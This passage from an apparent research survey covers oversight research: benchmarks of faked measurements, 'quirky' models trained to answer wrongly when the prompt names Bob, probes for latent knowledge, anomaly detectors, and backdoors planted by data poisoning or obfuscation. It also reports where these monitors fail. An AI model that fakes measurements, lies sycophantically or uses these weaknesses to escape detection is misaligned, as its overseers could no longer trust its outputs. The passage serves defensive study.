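The third dataset is more contrived. Each example gives a text and a numbered list of rules for changing it, and the task is to determine whether the condition in the last rule holds. If it does, an editor adds expressions of joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. The measurements check whether the edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference. Earlier rules can also produce all three. In one example, the text comes from a patent for an engine. Earlier rules add hopeful anticipation because the tone is technical, a discussion of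 prediction markets because the language is scientific, and a mention of an action film because the topic is niche. All three measurements are positive even though the last rule never applied.

The task in the fourth dataset is to determine whether a Python function does what its description requires, and the measurements are the results of five to ten tests. One function should add two numbers but doubles the first instead. It passes both of its tests because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The trusted set contains only functions of at most four lines, and the researchers removed any short function that was wrong but passed some tests.

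The table shows how common fakes are in the training data. The last column counts only the untrusted examples on which every measurement is positive.

| Dataset | Training examples | Fakes among all examples | Fakes among those that look good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | 25,000 in each version | 8% | 20% |
| Profit stories | 3,825 | 13% | about 45% |
| Edited texts | 5,313 | 2% | about 9% |
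| Python functions | 113,560 | 4.5% | about 11% |

### Turning a predictor into a detector

For each dataset, Roger and colleagues chose the smallest language model that could predict the measurements reasonably well. The smallest of these was a version of CodeGen with 350 million weights, used for the vault, and the largest was MPT, with 7 billion, used for the edited texts. All the techniques either fine-tune (further train) such a model or train a probe on its activations.

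The first of two simple baselines fine-tunes the model on the trusted set alone to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but the model may learn to recognise the appearance of success instead of the outcome. The second fine-tunes the model on both sets to predict the measurements, then uses its confidence as the score. This works only if the model is less confident in a positive result when the result is fake. The other techniques use this second model as their predictor. The most obvious of them trains a probe on the predictor's activations for trusted examples, which carries the same risk as the first baseline.

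**Probing for evidence of tampering** trains a probe on failed tampering attempts. If a program passes the shine check but fails the hardness check, someone has probably tampered with it. The probe learns to distinguish these inconsistent untrusted examples from the trusted ones, where nobody has tampered. Training excludes untrusted examples on which the measurements agree. The researchers then apply the probe to untrusted examples on which all measurements are positive, hoping that successful tampering looks similar to failed tampering inside the model.

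**Dirtiness probing** trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives. The untrusted positives include both real and fake successes, and the labels don't show which are fake. But if fakes are less like the trusted examples than real successes are, the probe should assign them a higher probability of being untrusted. Of the techniques tested, this is the closest to plain anomaly detection.

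**Probing after concept erasure** first removes the information about appearances. It averages the predictor's activations over untrusted examples with all measurements positive, does the same for the other untrusted examples, and takes the difference between the two averages as a direction *d*. It then deletes the part of each activation vector *z* that lies along this direction:

*z* → *z* − (*z* · *n*) *n*, where *n* = *d* / |*d*|.

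Finally, it trains a probe on what remains of the trusted examples.

A made-up example with two activations shows how this could work. The first is 1 when every check passes and the second is 1 when the diamond is there, so a real positive is (1, 1), a fake is (1, 0) and an open theft is (0, 0). If a fifth of the cases that pass every check are fakes, the average of those cases is (1, 0.8). Removing that direction leaves one number per case, which is about 0.16 for a real positive, 0 for an open theft and −0.62 for a fake. A probe that learns to rank trusted positives above trusted negatives will then rank fakes lowest. But if only 2% of the cases that pass every check are fakes, the number for a real positive is just 0.014, which noise could easily hide. In the vault experiments, this technique beat the others when fakes were common relative to real positives.

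**Exclusion fine-tuning** changes the predictor itself. In the vault example, the predictor has one output for each check and a fourth for whether all three pass. The technique trains the first three outputs on every example, and the fourth on every example except the untrusted ones that pass all three checks, since only those could be fakes. To predict the individual checks, the model must account for both the diamond and any tampering. The fourth output's training data contains no successful tampering, so that output may come to depend on the diamond alone.

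The technique had some success on the vault, with an AUROC of 0.89, but probably not because of the individual checks that were supposed to make it work. Roger and colleagues got 0.90 without those checks, by training only the fourth output on the same restricted data.

### Good results on two datasets

Probing for evidence of tampering did best on three of the four datasets. On the vault programs, it reached an AUROC of 0.93 with CodeGen, so it ranked a fake above a real positive in about 7 of every 100 pairs. Dirtiness probing reached 0.91. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), who later repeated both experiments, report in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that the evidence probe scored 0.86 on the stories.

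| Dataset and model | AUROC for predicting one measurement | Best detector | Compared with the simple baselines | Compared with training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs, CodeGen 350M | 0.97 | Evidence probe, 0.93 | Much better | Worse |
| Profit stories, Pythia 1.4B | 0.92 | Evidence probe, 0.86 | Much better | Far worse |
| Edited texts, MPT 7B | 0.84 | Evidence probe | Better | Far worse |
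| Python functions, CodeGen 2B | 0.77 | A simple baseline | – | Far worse |

The 2023 paper is inconsistent about how much room for improvement remains. According to its discussion, the best techniques on the first two datasets almost match probes trained on true labels, but according to its results section, none comes close. The results section's description fits the stories better, because a probe trained on true labels was nearly perfect there. Some probes trained only on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, which means they usually ranked fakes above real successes.

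Anyone using a detector also needs a threshold for rejecting examples. On the vault programs, the researchers fitted two bell curves to the scores of all good-looking examples, assumed that the lower one represented the fakes, and set the threshold so that about 5% of the fakes would pass. The evidence probe let through 3.8% of the fakes and the dirtiness probe 3.5%. This method works when the scores form two clear groups, which may not happen in more varied data.

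Further tests on the vault dataset gave mixed evidence about how well these results generalize. The detectors did about as well on programs built from templates absent from their training data. They also did about as well after the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, which suggests that the detectors relied more on patterns in the generated programs than on the model's existing knowledge of Python. With smaller Pythia models of 70 to 410 million weights, every technique did worse, and the results depended heavily on which templates were missing from the training data.

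### Why the evidence probe failed elsewhere

The evidence probe is based on the assumption that measurements disagree because someone tampered with them. This holds fairly well for the vault and the stories, but not for the Python functions. A function that passes some tests and fails others usually has an ordinary bug, so the probe learns to recognise ordinary bugs, which may have little in common with the faults that every test misses. In the edited texts, measurements often disagree by chance. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether their techniques failed on these two datasets because the techniques are weak or because the datasets don't resemble real tampering closely enough.

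The evidence probe also had a more worrying weakness. It stopped working when the researchers added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. Like the human simulator, the probe had apparently learned to detect whether the overseer would notice something, and the overseer notices nothing when a fake succeeds.

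Stating the auditor's findings in the text is unrealistic, but a capable model that plans to deceive an auditor would have to predict those findings anyway. Some versions of the technique skipped training the model to predict the measurements and only trained the whole model to look for evidence of tampering. They still reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. Training a model to predict what an overseer will see may therefore make this kind of mistake more likely, though the predictor in the vault is also supposed to learn this way.

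### From written fakes to real tampering

The benchmark's fakes come from hand-written templates and prompts, or from faulty functions that happened to pass their tests. No model in the experiments had an incentive to tamper, and the fakes were not optimized to escape a particular detector. An AI system trained against a detector might find fakes that the detector misses, just as coding agents find gaps in tests. Roger and colleagues proposed training a model in a setting that rewards tampering, then checking whether a detector can be used to train it to do the task honestly. Such a model would also have to understand its own tampering well enough to carry it out, so there would be less doubt that it had hidden knowledge to extract.

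The trusted set is also cleaner than overseers could expect in practice. The researchers knew which templates could produce fakes, and they used the true answers to remove troublesome short functions. Real overseers would have to judge which cases they understood, and if they overlooked one kind of tampering, the detector would receive fakes labelled as honest.

Skilled tampering could also deprive the evidence probe of training data. A system that gets a lower reward whenever measurements conflict will learn to avoid conflicts, either by doing the task or by faking every measurement. In both cases, the probe has few examples of failed tampering to learn from. To produce more, people could stage partial tampering themselves, or train a copy of the model with a weaker penalty for conflicting measurements in an environment where tampering does little harm. It is not yet known whether the model's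 internal activity in these examples would resemble its activity during real tampering.

Outsiders can cause false alarms here, as in the test that leaves out some of a plan's steps. If the AI system stops a thief from interfering with the cameras, the probe may still flag the case, which would discourage the system from protecting its sensors.

The researchers deliberately ruled out the easy solution of asking a capable language model what happened in each text. This would work on at least some of the datasets, since the truth labels for the stories come from GPT-4's answers. They expected it to fail when a model has information that people lack, because the model has learned from human writing and might give the answer a person would give. They thought smaller models trained to predict measurements would better imitate that situation. This is a reasonable choice for a benchmark, but it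 means the scores don't show how often current models would report tampering if asked.

### Little use since 2023

Other researchers have made little use of these datasets. The main exception is a 2025 paper by Daniels and colleagues, who repeated the evidence probe on the vault programs and the stories and got higher scores, 0.985 and 0.961. They suspect that small differences in how the predictors were trained explain the gap, and advise against comparing the two sets of figures directly. If such small differences can cut the technique's error rate by more than two thirds, it needs many repetitions before anyone can say how well it works.

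They also tested their own method, ACE, which needs no examples of failed tampering. It trains two classifiers to give the right answers on the trusted set, and to disagree more confidently on the untrusted examples where they already differ most, in the hope that one will track the outcome and the other the appearance of it. In these data, the checks always pass when the diamond is there, so the two should disagree only when the diamond is missing but the checks pass. The classifier to use is therefore the one that answers no when the other answers yes.

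ACE does not use the measurements on untrusted examples. On the vault programs, its AUROC was still within 0.01 of the evidence probe's. On the stories, it did much better than the simple baselines but worse than the probe. Daniels and colleagues suggest ACE could help when an AI system is skilled enough never to leave traces of a failed attempt.

The method requires an assumed rate of disagreement between the classifiers, and it works poorly if that rate is too high. The researchers set it at 10%, about the actual share of fakes in the untrusted data. Overseers of a real system would not know that share, but Daniels and colleagues found on image datasets that they could get a useful estimate by trying several values and watching for a drop in performance. Two classifiers can also meet the method's requirements by disagreeing about a feature of the programs unrelated to the diamond.

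## Language models trained to be wrong in one context

The models in the tampering experiments may not have worked out the truth that the detectors were supposed to extract. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) reduced this doubt in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training models to give both right and wrong answers to the same questions. A quirky model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes systematic errors if it contains "Bob".

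Mallen and colleagues built 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, each with its own rule for Bob. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob says yes if it lies east of Greenwich, so he is right about Berlin and wrong about New York. When asked whether a sum is correct, he accepts only results whose first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78. To decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he checks whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never". They fine-tuned eight openly available models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, on each dataset separately, which produced 96 quirky models.

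Bob stands in for a model that has learned to repeat its overseers' mistakes, or to say whatever they find convincing. The same network can give correct answers when the prompt contains Alice, so its errors with Bob don't just reflect a lack of information. The researchers have the correct answers, which they can withhold from a probe and then use to grade it.

A probe would not necessarily find the truth in a quirky model's activations. The model might compute only the answer that fits the name in the prompt, in which case the truth would be absent when it answers as Bob. Or it might compute the correct answer every time and switch to Bob's near the end, in which case a probe could read the truth while the model gave a wrong answer.

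### From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones

Mallen and colleagues ranked the questions by difficulty, using measures such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or a city's population. To imitate overseers who can label only the cases they understand, they trained probes on the easiest quarter, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt.

Like the reporter in the vault, such a probe can get a perfect training score in two ways. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the probe may learn to read either one. On Bob's questions, a probe that reads the model's upcoming answer will repeat Bob's errors.

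Mallen and colleagues compare each probe's AUROC with a floor and a ceiling. The floor comes from a probe trained to give Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from one trained to give correct answers in Alice's. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor averaged 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, which recovers 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When the researchers trained probes on Alice's questions of every difficulty and tested them on all of Bob's, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap.

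| Probe trained on Alice's easy questions | Share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Difference in means | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 60% |

All five probes compute a weighted sum of activations. Logistic regression chooses the weights that best predict the labels. The difference in means uses the average activations for true examples minus the average for false ones as the weights. Linear discriminant analysis adjusts that difference for how the activations vary together. For a contrast pair, the researchers run the model on the question twice, once with each possible answer added, and give the probe both sets of activations.

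The results also depended on the layer. Early layers contained little information about the answer. Probes trained only on Alice's prompts usually still gave the truth on Bob's prompts when applied to the middle layers, but on later layers they sometimes gave Bob's answers instead. They did not reliably find the truth in the last layer, though it was still present there. A probe trained on that layer with correct labels for Bob's prompts scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's.

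Overseers couldn't pick the layer by checking which one works on Bob's questions, so Mallen and colleagues used a rule that needs only questions like those in training. It selects the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over guessing is at least 95% of the best layer's. If guessing scores 0.50 and the best layer scores 0.90, the rule selects the first layer that reaches 0.88.

Results also varied by dataset. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on hemispheres and on the sentiment of product reviews, but only 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. Some success in arithmetic is unsurprising, because the natural way to apply Bob's rule is to work out the correct result and then change its first digit. But the method also recovered 86% on the pairs of sentences, where the model could answer as Bob by checking for words like "not" without using the sentences' meaning. This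 is better evidence that the models compute the truth even when they don't need it to answer.

The result was fairly sensitive to details of the set-up. When the researchers used Mistral 7B and phrased the questions in ten or more ways, the average share recovered fell from 63% to 41%, though the best method's share fell only four points. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights, instead of a small set of added ones, lowered the best method's share from 76% to 69%.

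### Looking for truth without labels

The probes described so far need correct labels for at least the easy questions. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the method records the activations for the question followed by "Yes" and for the question followed by "No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

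(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises low confidence. If *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because swapping the two ends changes nothing. In practice, researchers have used a few labels to settle this.

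On ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. For one model, UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This difference may not be evidence of latent knowledge, because the researchers noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models. The added text may have made UnifiedQA worse at answering questions, rather than leading it to give answers it represented as false.

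A more serious problem is that many things besides truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let *h* be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others. If a probe sets *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*, the two probabilities always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The property a probe learns therefore depends on which is most prominent in the activations.

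To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes then did no better than chance at telling good reviews from bad ones, and many sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another experiment, the prompt stated what a character thought of the review, and the probes' outputs matched the character's opinion. The researchers warn that these probes may only have detected whether the answer repeated the character's word. They still expect the problem to persist in more sophisticated methods, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict human writing, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. A probe that finds such a belief would behave like the human simulator. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) partly addresses the problem by grouping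 similar contrast pairs and subtracting a separate average for each group.

On the quirky models, contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions. Its main attraction is that it can also learn from hard questions that nobody can label, but when they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's, the share fell to 15%. One advantage over the labelled methods was that it rarely switched to Bob's answers. A probe that did well on Alice's easy questions usually did well on Bob's hard ones too.

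Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods, including probes trained on easy labelled tasks, on Llama 3.1 models. In one dataset, each public statement has a political leaning and a verdict on its accuracy. When the prompt was about accuracy, most methods detected the political leaning instead. The researchers also tried training sets in which nearly every example had the same answer, and questions with no definite answer. No method reliably did well. Combining labelled easy examples with unlabelled hard ones, or combining several probes, helped only partly. The results on quirky models may therefore depend on truth being more prominent in the quirky-model datasets than in real use.

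### Measuring distance from the normal cases

An overseer could also try to detect when a model is answering as Bob, without finding out the right answer. Mallen and colleagues call this mechanistic anomaly detection, though their detector uses a standard statistical measure and not an explanation of the model's behaviour. The measure is Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance of a case from the average of the normal cases, adjusted for how much each feature varies and for how the features vary together:

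*d*(*x*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)).

Here *x* is the list of features for the new case, *μ* is their average over the normal cases, and Σ is the table of their variances and covariances. For two features with average 0, variance 1 and correlation *r*, the distance of the point (*a*, *b*) is

√((*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²)).

Suppose the correlation is 0.9. The point (2, 2) has a distance of √(0.8 / 0.19), or about 2.1, and (2, −2) has a distance of √(15.2 / 0.19), or about 8.9. The second point is far more unusual because the features normally rise and fall together. A factory that checked its measurements one at a time would treat the two points alike, since each feature is two standard deviations from its average in both.

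Mallen and colleagues used the outputs of probes on all the layers as features, and calculated their average and covariances from Alice's easy questions. Probes on different layers normally agree, so an example where a middle-layer probe outputs "true" and a late-layer probe outputs "false" would resemble the point (2, −2). The best versions of the detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95, without learning from any examples of Bob's behaviour. They were almost perfect on most datasets and did worst on capitals, book authors and science questions, where the models behaved more similarly as Alice and as Bob.

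### More names and a second model

A detector could do well on this test by noticing that the name was not "Alice", because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced the two names with 16 that call for correct answers and 16 that call for Bob's errors. The trusted set contains only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test questions are hard and use twelve other names of each kind, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicates an error. With the extra names, the Mahalanobis detector did no better on any task except modular addition (addition in which the total starts again from zero at 113), and it did much worse on many tasks.

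The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and report results for five arithmetic tasks and five others. Their detectors used several kinds of features:

- the activations themselves;
- attribution, an estimate of how the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the output of each attention head (a component that passes information between words) took its average value;
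- the same kind of estimate for a probe that predicts the model's answer;
- the score of a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from facts;
- how much the model's answer changed when the question was rephrased to suggest that the answer is no;
- the activations after a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks them down into a large set of features of which only a few are active at once, or after a normalising flow, a network that converts them to a simpler distribution.

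To turn these features into scores, they used Mahalanobis distance and also the local outlier factor, which is high when a case lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do. For the sparse autoencoder, they counted active features that had never been active on trusted examples. These "online" rules use only trusted examples, as an overseer would have to in order to catch an anomaly the first time it occurs. "Offline" rules also use all the unlabelled test cases. The best of these, called quantum entropy, uses directions in which the test cases vary much more than the trusted ones.

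| Features | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attribution for a probe | Mahalanobis distance | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Attribution for a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.74 |
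| Misconception probe | Its own score | 0.64 | – |
| Rephrasing | Change in the answer | 0.51 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | – | 0.74 |
| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.74 |
| Activations, offline | Quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.79 |

These average AUROCs conceal very large differences between tasks. The next table gives the average and the best result among the online detectors.

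| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Pairs of sentences | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

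Problems with the training and the data explain some of the poor results. Llama did not learn to behave differently as Bob on hemispheres, pairs of sentences or science questions, so there was little for a detector to find. Without those three tasks, Llama's average for the local outlier factor on activations would rise from 0.76 to 0.84, close to Mistral's. On the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so Alice's hard questions also looked unusual. But most detectors did little better than guessing on populations and sentiment, even though Llama did learn Bob's behaviour on those tasks.

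Using more detectors did not help much, because most succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of the sparse autoencoder. They all did well when the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts were far apart relative to the overall variation. Attribution gave a more independent signal, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining it with activations did not improve the results.

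Because no detector worked across all models and tasks, Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and tests.

### What the researchers dropped

EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, had hoped that attribution would do better than activations alone because it measures what the model uses to reach its answer. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these more mechanistic methods consistently did. The misconception probe also failed, according to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*. The group also tried the Mahalanobis detector on images altered to fool a classifier. It got an AUROC of around 0.8 for an ordinary classifier but did no better than chance for one trained to resist such images.

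In a side experiment on how quirky models work, the researchers replaced some activations from an Alice-like prompt with those from the same question under a Bob-like name, to find which connections most affected the answer. On several datasets, a connection between Mistral's last two layers had a large effect, which fits the finding that the truth is easiest to read in the middle layers. The method can't serve as a detector because it requires known examples of Bob's behaviour.

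EleutherAI developed its methods on Mistral and held out Llama as a final check. Its *MAD research update 2* calls the Llama results discouraging because they suggest that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. Sparse autoencoders and normalising flows did no better than Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations, and the group gave the work a lower priority pending a substantially new idea.

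### Detecting the name or the mechanism

A detector could score highly without detecting a change in how a model reaches its answer. The models were fine-tuned on all 32 names and had to learn which ones required wrong answers. They probably represent this distinction somewhere, and a detector could rely on that representation alone.

Mistral's results on modular addition support this suspicion. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition among the tasks on which the model failed to learn Bob's behaviour, yet the best detector separated the two kinds of prompts with an AUROC of 0.999. The model may have processed the Bob-like prompts differently without giving Bob's answers, but the names are a simpler explanation for the separation.

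Detectors also did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on those where they disagree. With quantum entropy on Mistral, the AUROCs were 0.93 and 0.96. A good detector should produce this pattern, because it should flag a right answer that comes from a bad rule. But a detector that only recognised the kind of name would produce it too, so these figures can't show which of the two the detectors are picking up. Keenan and colleagues' newer method doesn't use activations, but they tested it mainly on planted triggers, which raise a similar question.

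The training also makes the task easier than it might be in practice. Quirky models are trained on correct answers to hard questions whenever the prompt contains "Alice", which directly encourages them to represent the truth about those questions. Training a model only on the judgements of fallible people does not encourage this, although the model may have learned the truth earlier. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might also use a single mechanism for all questions, which matches the truth wherever people can check the answer and departs from it only where they can't. An anomaly detector would then have no change of mechanism to flag.

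Errors that arise from more ordinary training may be harder to detect with probes than Bob's. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B and found that those trained on any of five types of true and false statements worked on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types, including sycophantic lies, did well, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect them. Probes transferred much better between sycophancy and the other types in models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants.

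## Networks with hidden triggers as a test case

The names in a quirky model work much like the trigger of a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains that trigger. An attacker might train an image classifier on ordinary photographs, plus some that carry a small checkerboard pattern and the label "aeroplane". The classifier then recognises aeroplanes by features such as wings, but it also labels anything with the checkerboard an aeroplane. It gives the same answer for two reasons, as the vault's predictor does when it forecasts a picture of a diamond. The attacker knows which reason applies to each photograph.

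In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post, Christiano recommended backdoors as a practical test. Researchers can plant them even in tiny models, and any method that detects unusual mechanisms should detect them. The test becomes much harder if the defender must choose a detection method before the attacker decides how to plant the backdoor. Christiano thought that winning reliably under this rule would be meaningful evidence that people can tell a model's mechanisms apart. Detectors built for computer security often assume that the trigger is a rare codeword or pattern, but Johnston and colleagues point out that anomaly detection makes no assumption about how the behaviour arises.

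### Finding a backdoor and recognising its trigger

An overseer could examine a model for a backdoor before anyone uses it, but they would have to find a trigger they have never seen. Alternatively, the overseer could check each input as it arrives. An attack input contains the trigger, so the overseer only has to notice that the model is handling that input unusually. Christiano expected this to be radically easier. It is also closer to the vault example, where the overseers already have the suspicious plan and need to know why its footage looks good.

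The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes a 2022 result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who planted a backdoor in a simple kind of model by tampering with the random numbers used to train it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can feasibly distinguish the altered model from a normal one, even with full access to its weights. The same researchers showed that a defender can still remove the trigger's effect as inputs arrive by averaging the model's answers over small random changes to each input, if those answers vary smoothly enough.

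Ordinary backdoors are easier to find. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft researchers built for language models. Backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to repeat some of its training data and collects the strings that recur. It then tests which of these strings produce an abnormal attention pattern and unusually predictable output. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed reply and none of 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

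Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested without running the model, but the method failed against an attacker who had adapted to it. Triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, are harder to recover. The methods in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* recovered them from toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

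### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognise a trigger on arrival, whatever the attacker does. They study functions that output 0 or 1, in a game with four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from some agreed class.
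2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which it is.

The backdoored function must differ from the original on the trigger but hardly anywhere else:

*f*\*(*x*\*) ≠ *f*(*x*\*), and Pr(*f*\*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*.

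The defender has a complete description of the function and can run it on as many random inputs as time allows.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ. Either function could then be the original, so the defender could only guess. The attacker must also choose *f* before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could make *f* the strange function and *f*\* the normal one, which would remove a backdoor instead of adding one.

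With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, *d*. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, rules of the form "output 1 if the number is at least *t*" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer for a single number, but for two numbers they can never give 1 for the smaller and 0 for the larger. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

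max(½, 1 − Θ(*dε*)),

where Θ(*dε*) means *dε* up to a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time if *ε* is tiny compared with 1/*d*.

The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function from examples. The defender runs the suspect function on random inputs and uses the results to predict its output on the input being checked. The defender repeats this many times with fresh random inputs and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the result differs from the suspect function's actual output, the defender reports a trigger. This works because a small enough sample probably contains no input on which *f* and *f*\* differ, so the defender is in effect learning the original function.

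Suppose *d* is a billion and the two functions differ on at most one input in a trillion. Under the proof's method, each prediction would use about 200 billion examples, with at most a one in five chance that they include an input where the functions differ. With enough votes, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. If *ε* is much larger than 1/*d*, the attacker can take *d* inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible and change the answer on one of them. The changed function is also a normal member of the class, so it gives the defender no sign of the change.

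### When defence is feasible

The learning method in that proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders limited to polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They again assume that *ε* is small enough.

If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples to any desired accuracy, the defender can use it in the same voting strategy, so efficient learning makes efficient defence possible. But efficient defence doesn't imply efficient learning, at least if all parties can consult a shared source of random answers (the random oracle model). Christiano and colleagues show this by constructing a class of functions that look random, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. Nobody can learn such a function efficiently, but defence is trivial because the attacker can't find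 a second function close enough to the first. The researchers still lack a natural class that is easy to defend and hard to learn.

No efficient defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can express roughly what neural networks can. This assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation, the program scrambling described earlier, is possible. The attacker starts with a scrambled function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, and changes its output only on the trigger. Even when given the trigger, a polynomial-time defender does only negligibly better than guessing.

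A defender who had the attacker's key could easily detect the change. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a precise construction, but the Alignment Research Center argues that trained networks are already obscure in a looser sense, since researchers mostly can't work out how they function. In the short talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) concluded that it may be productive to examine the training data and watch the model during training to see when the backdoor enters.

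*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) describes a limit on what attackers can hide by poisoning data, which means adding corrupted examples to a model's training set. The result covers backdoors for which the labels of poisoned examples are the only source of information about the trigger rule. The model has to learn the rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same training and learn it too, so obfuscation gives the attacker no advantage.

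Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using triggers made of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the attackers' models followed it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, accuracy stayed at about 50% for both sides. The theorem doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights. It also assumes that the defender has labelled triggers, but the vault's overseers have no labelled examples of successful tampering.

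### Looking at how the answer arises

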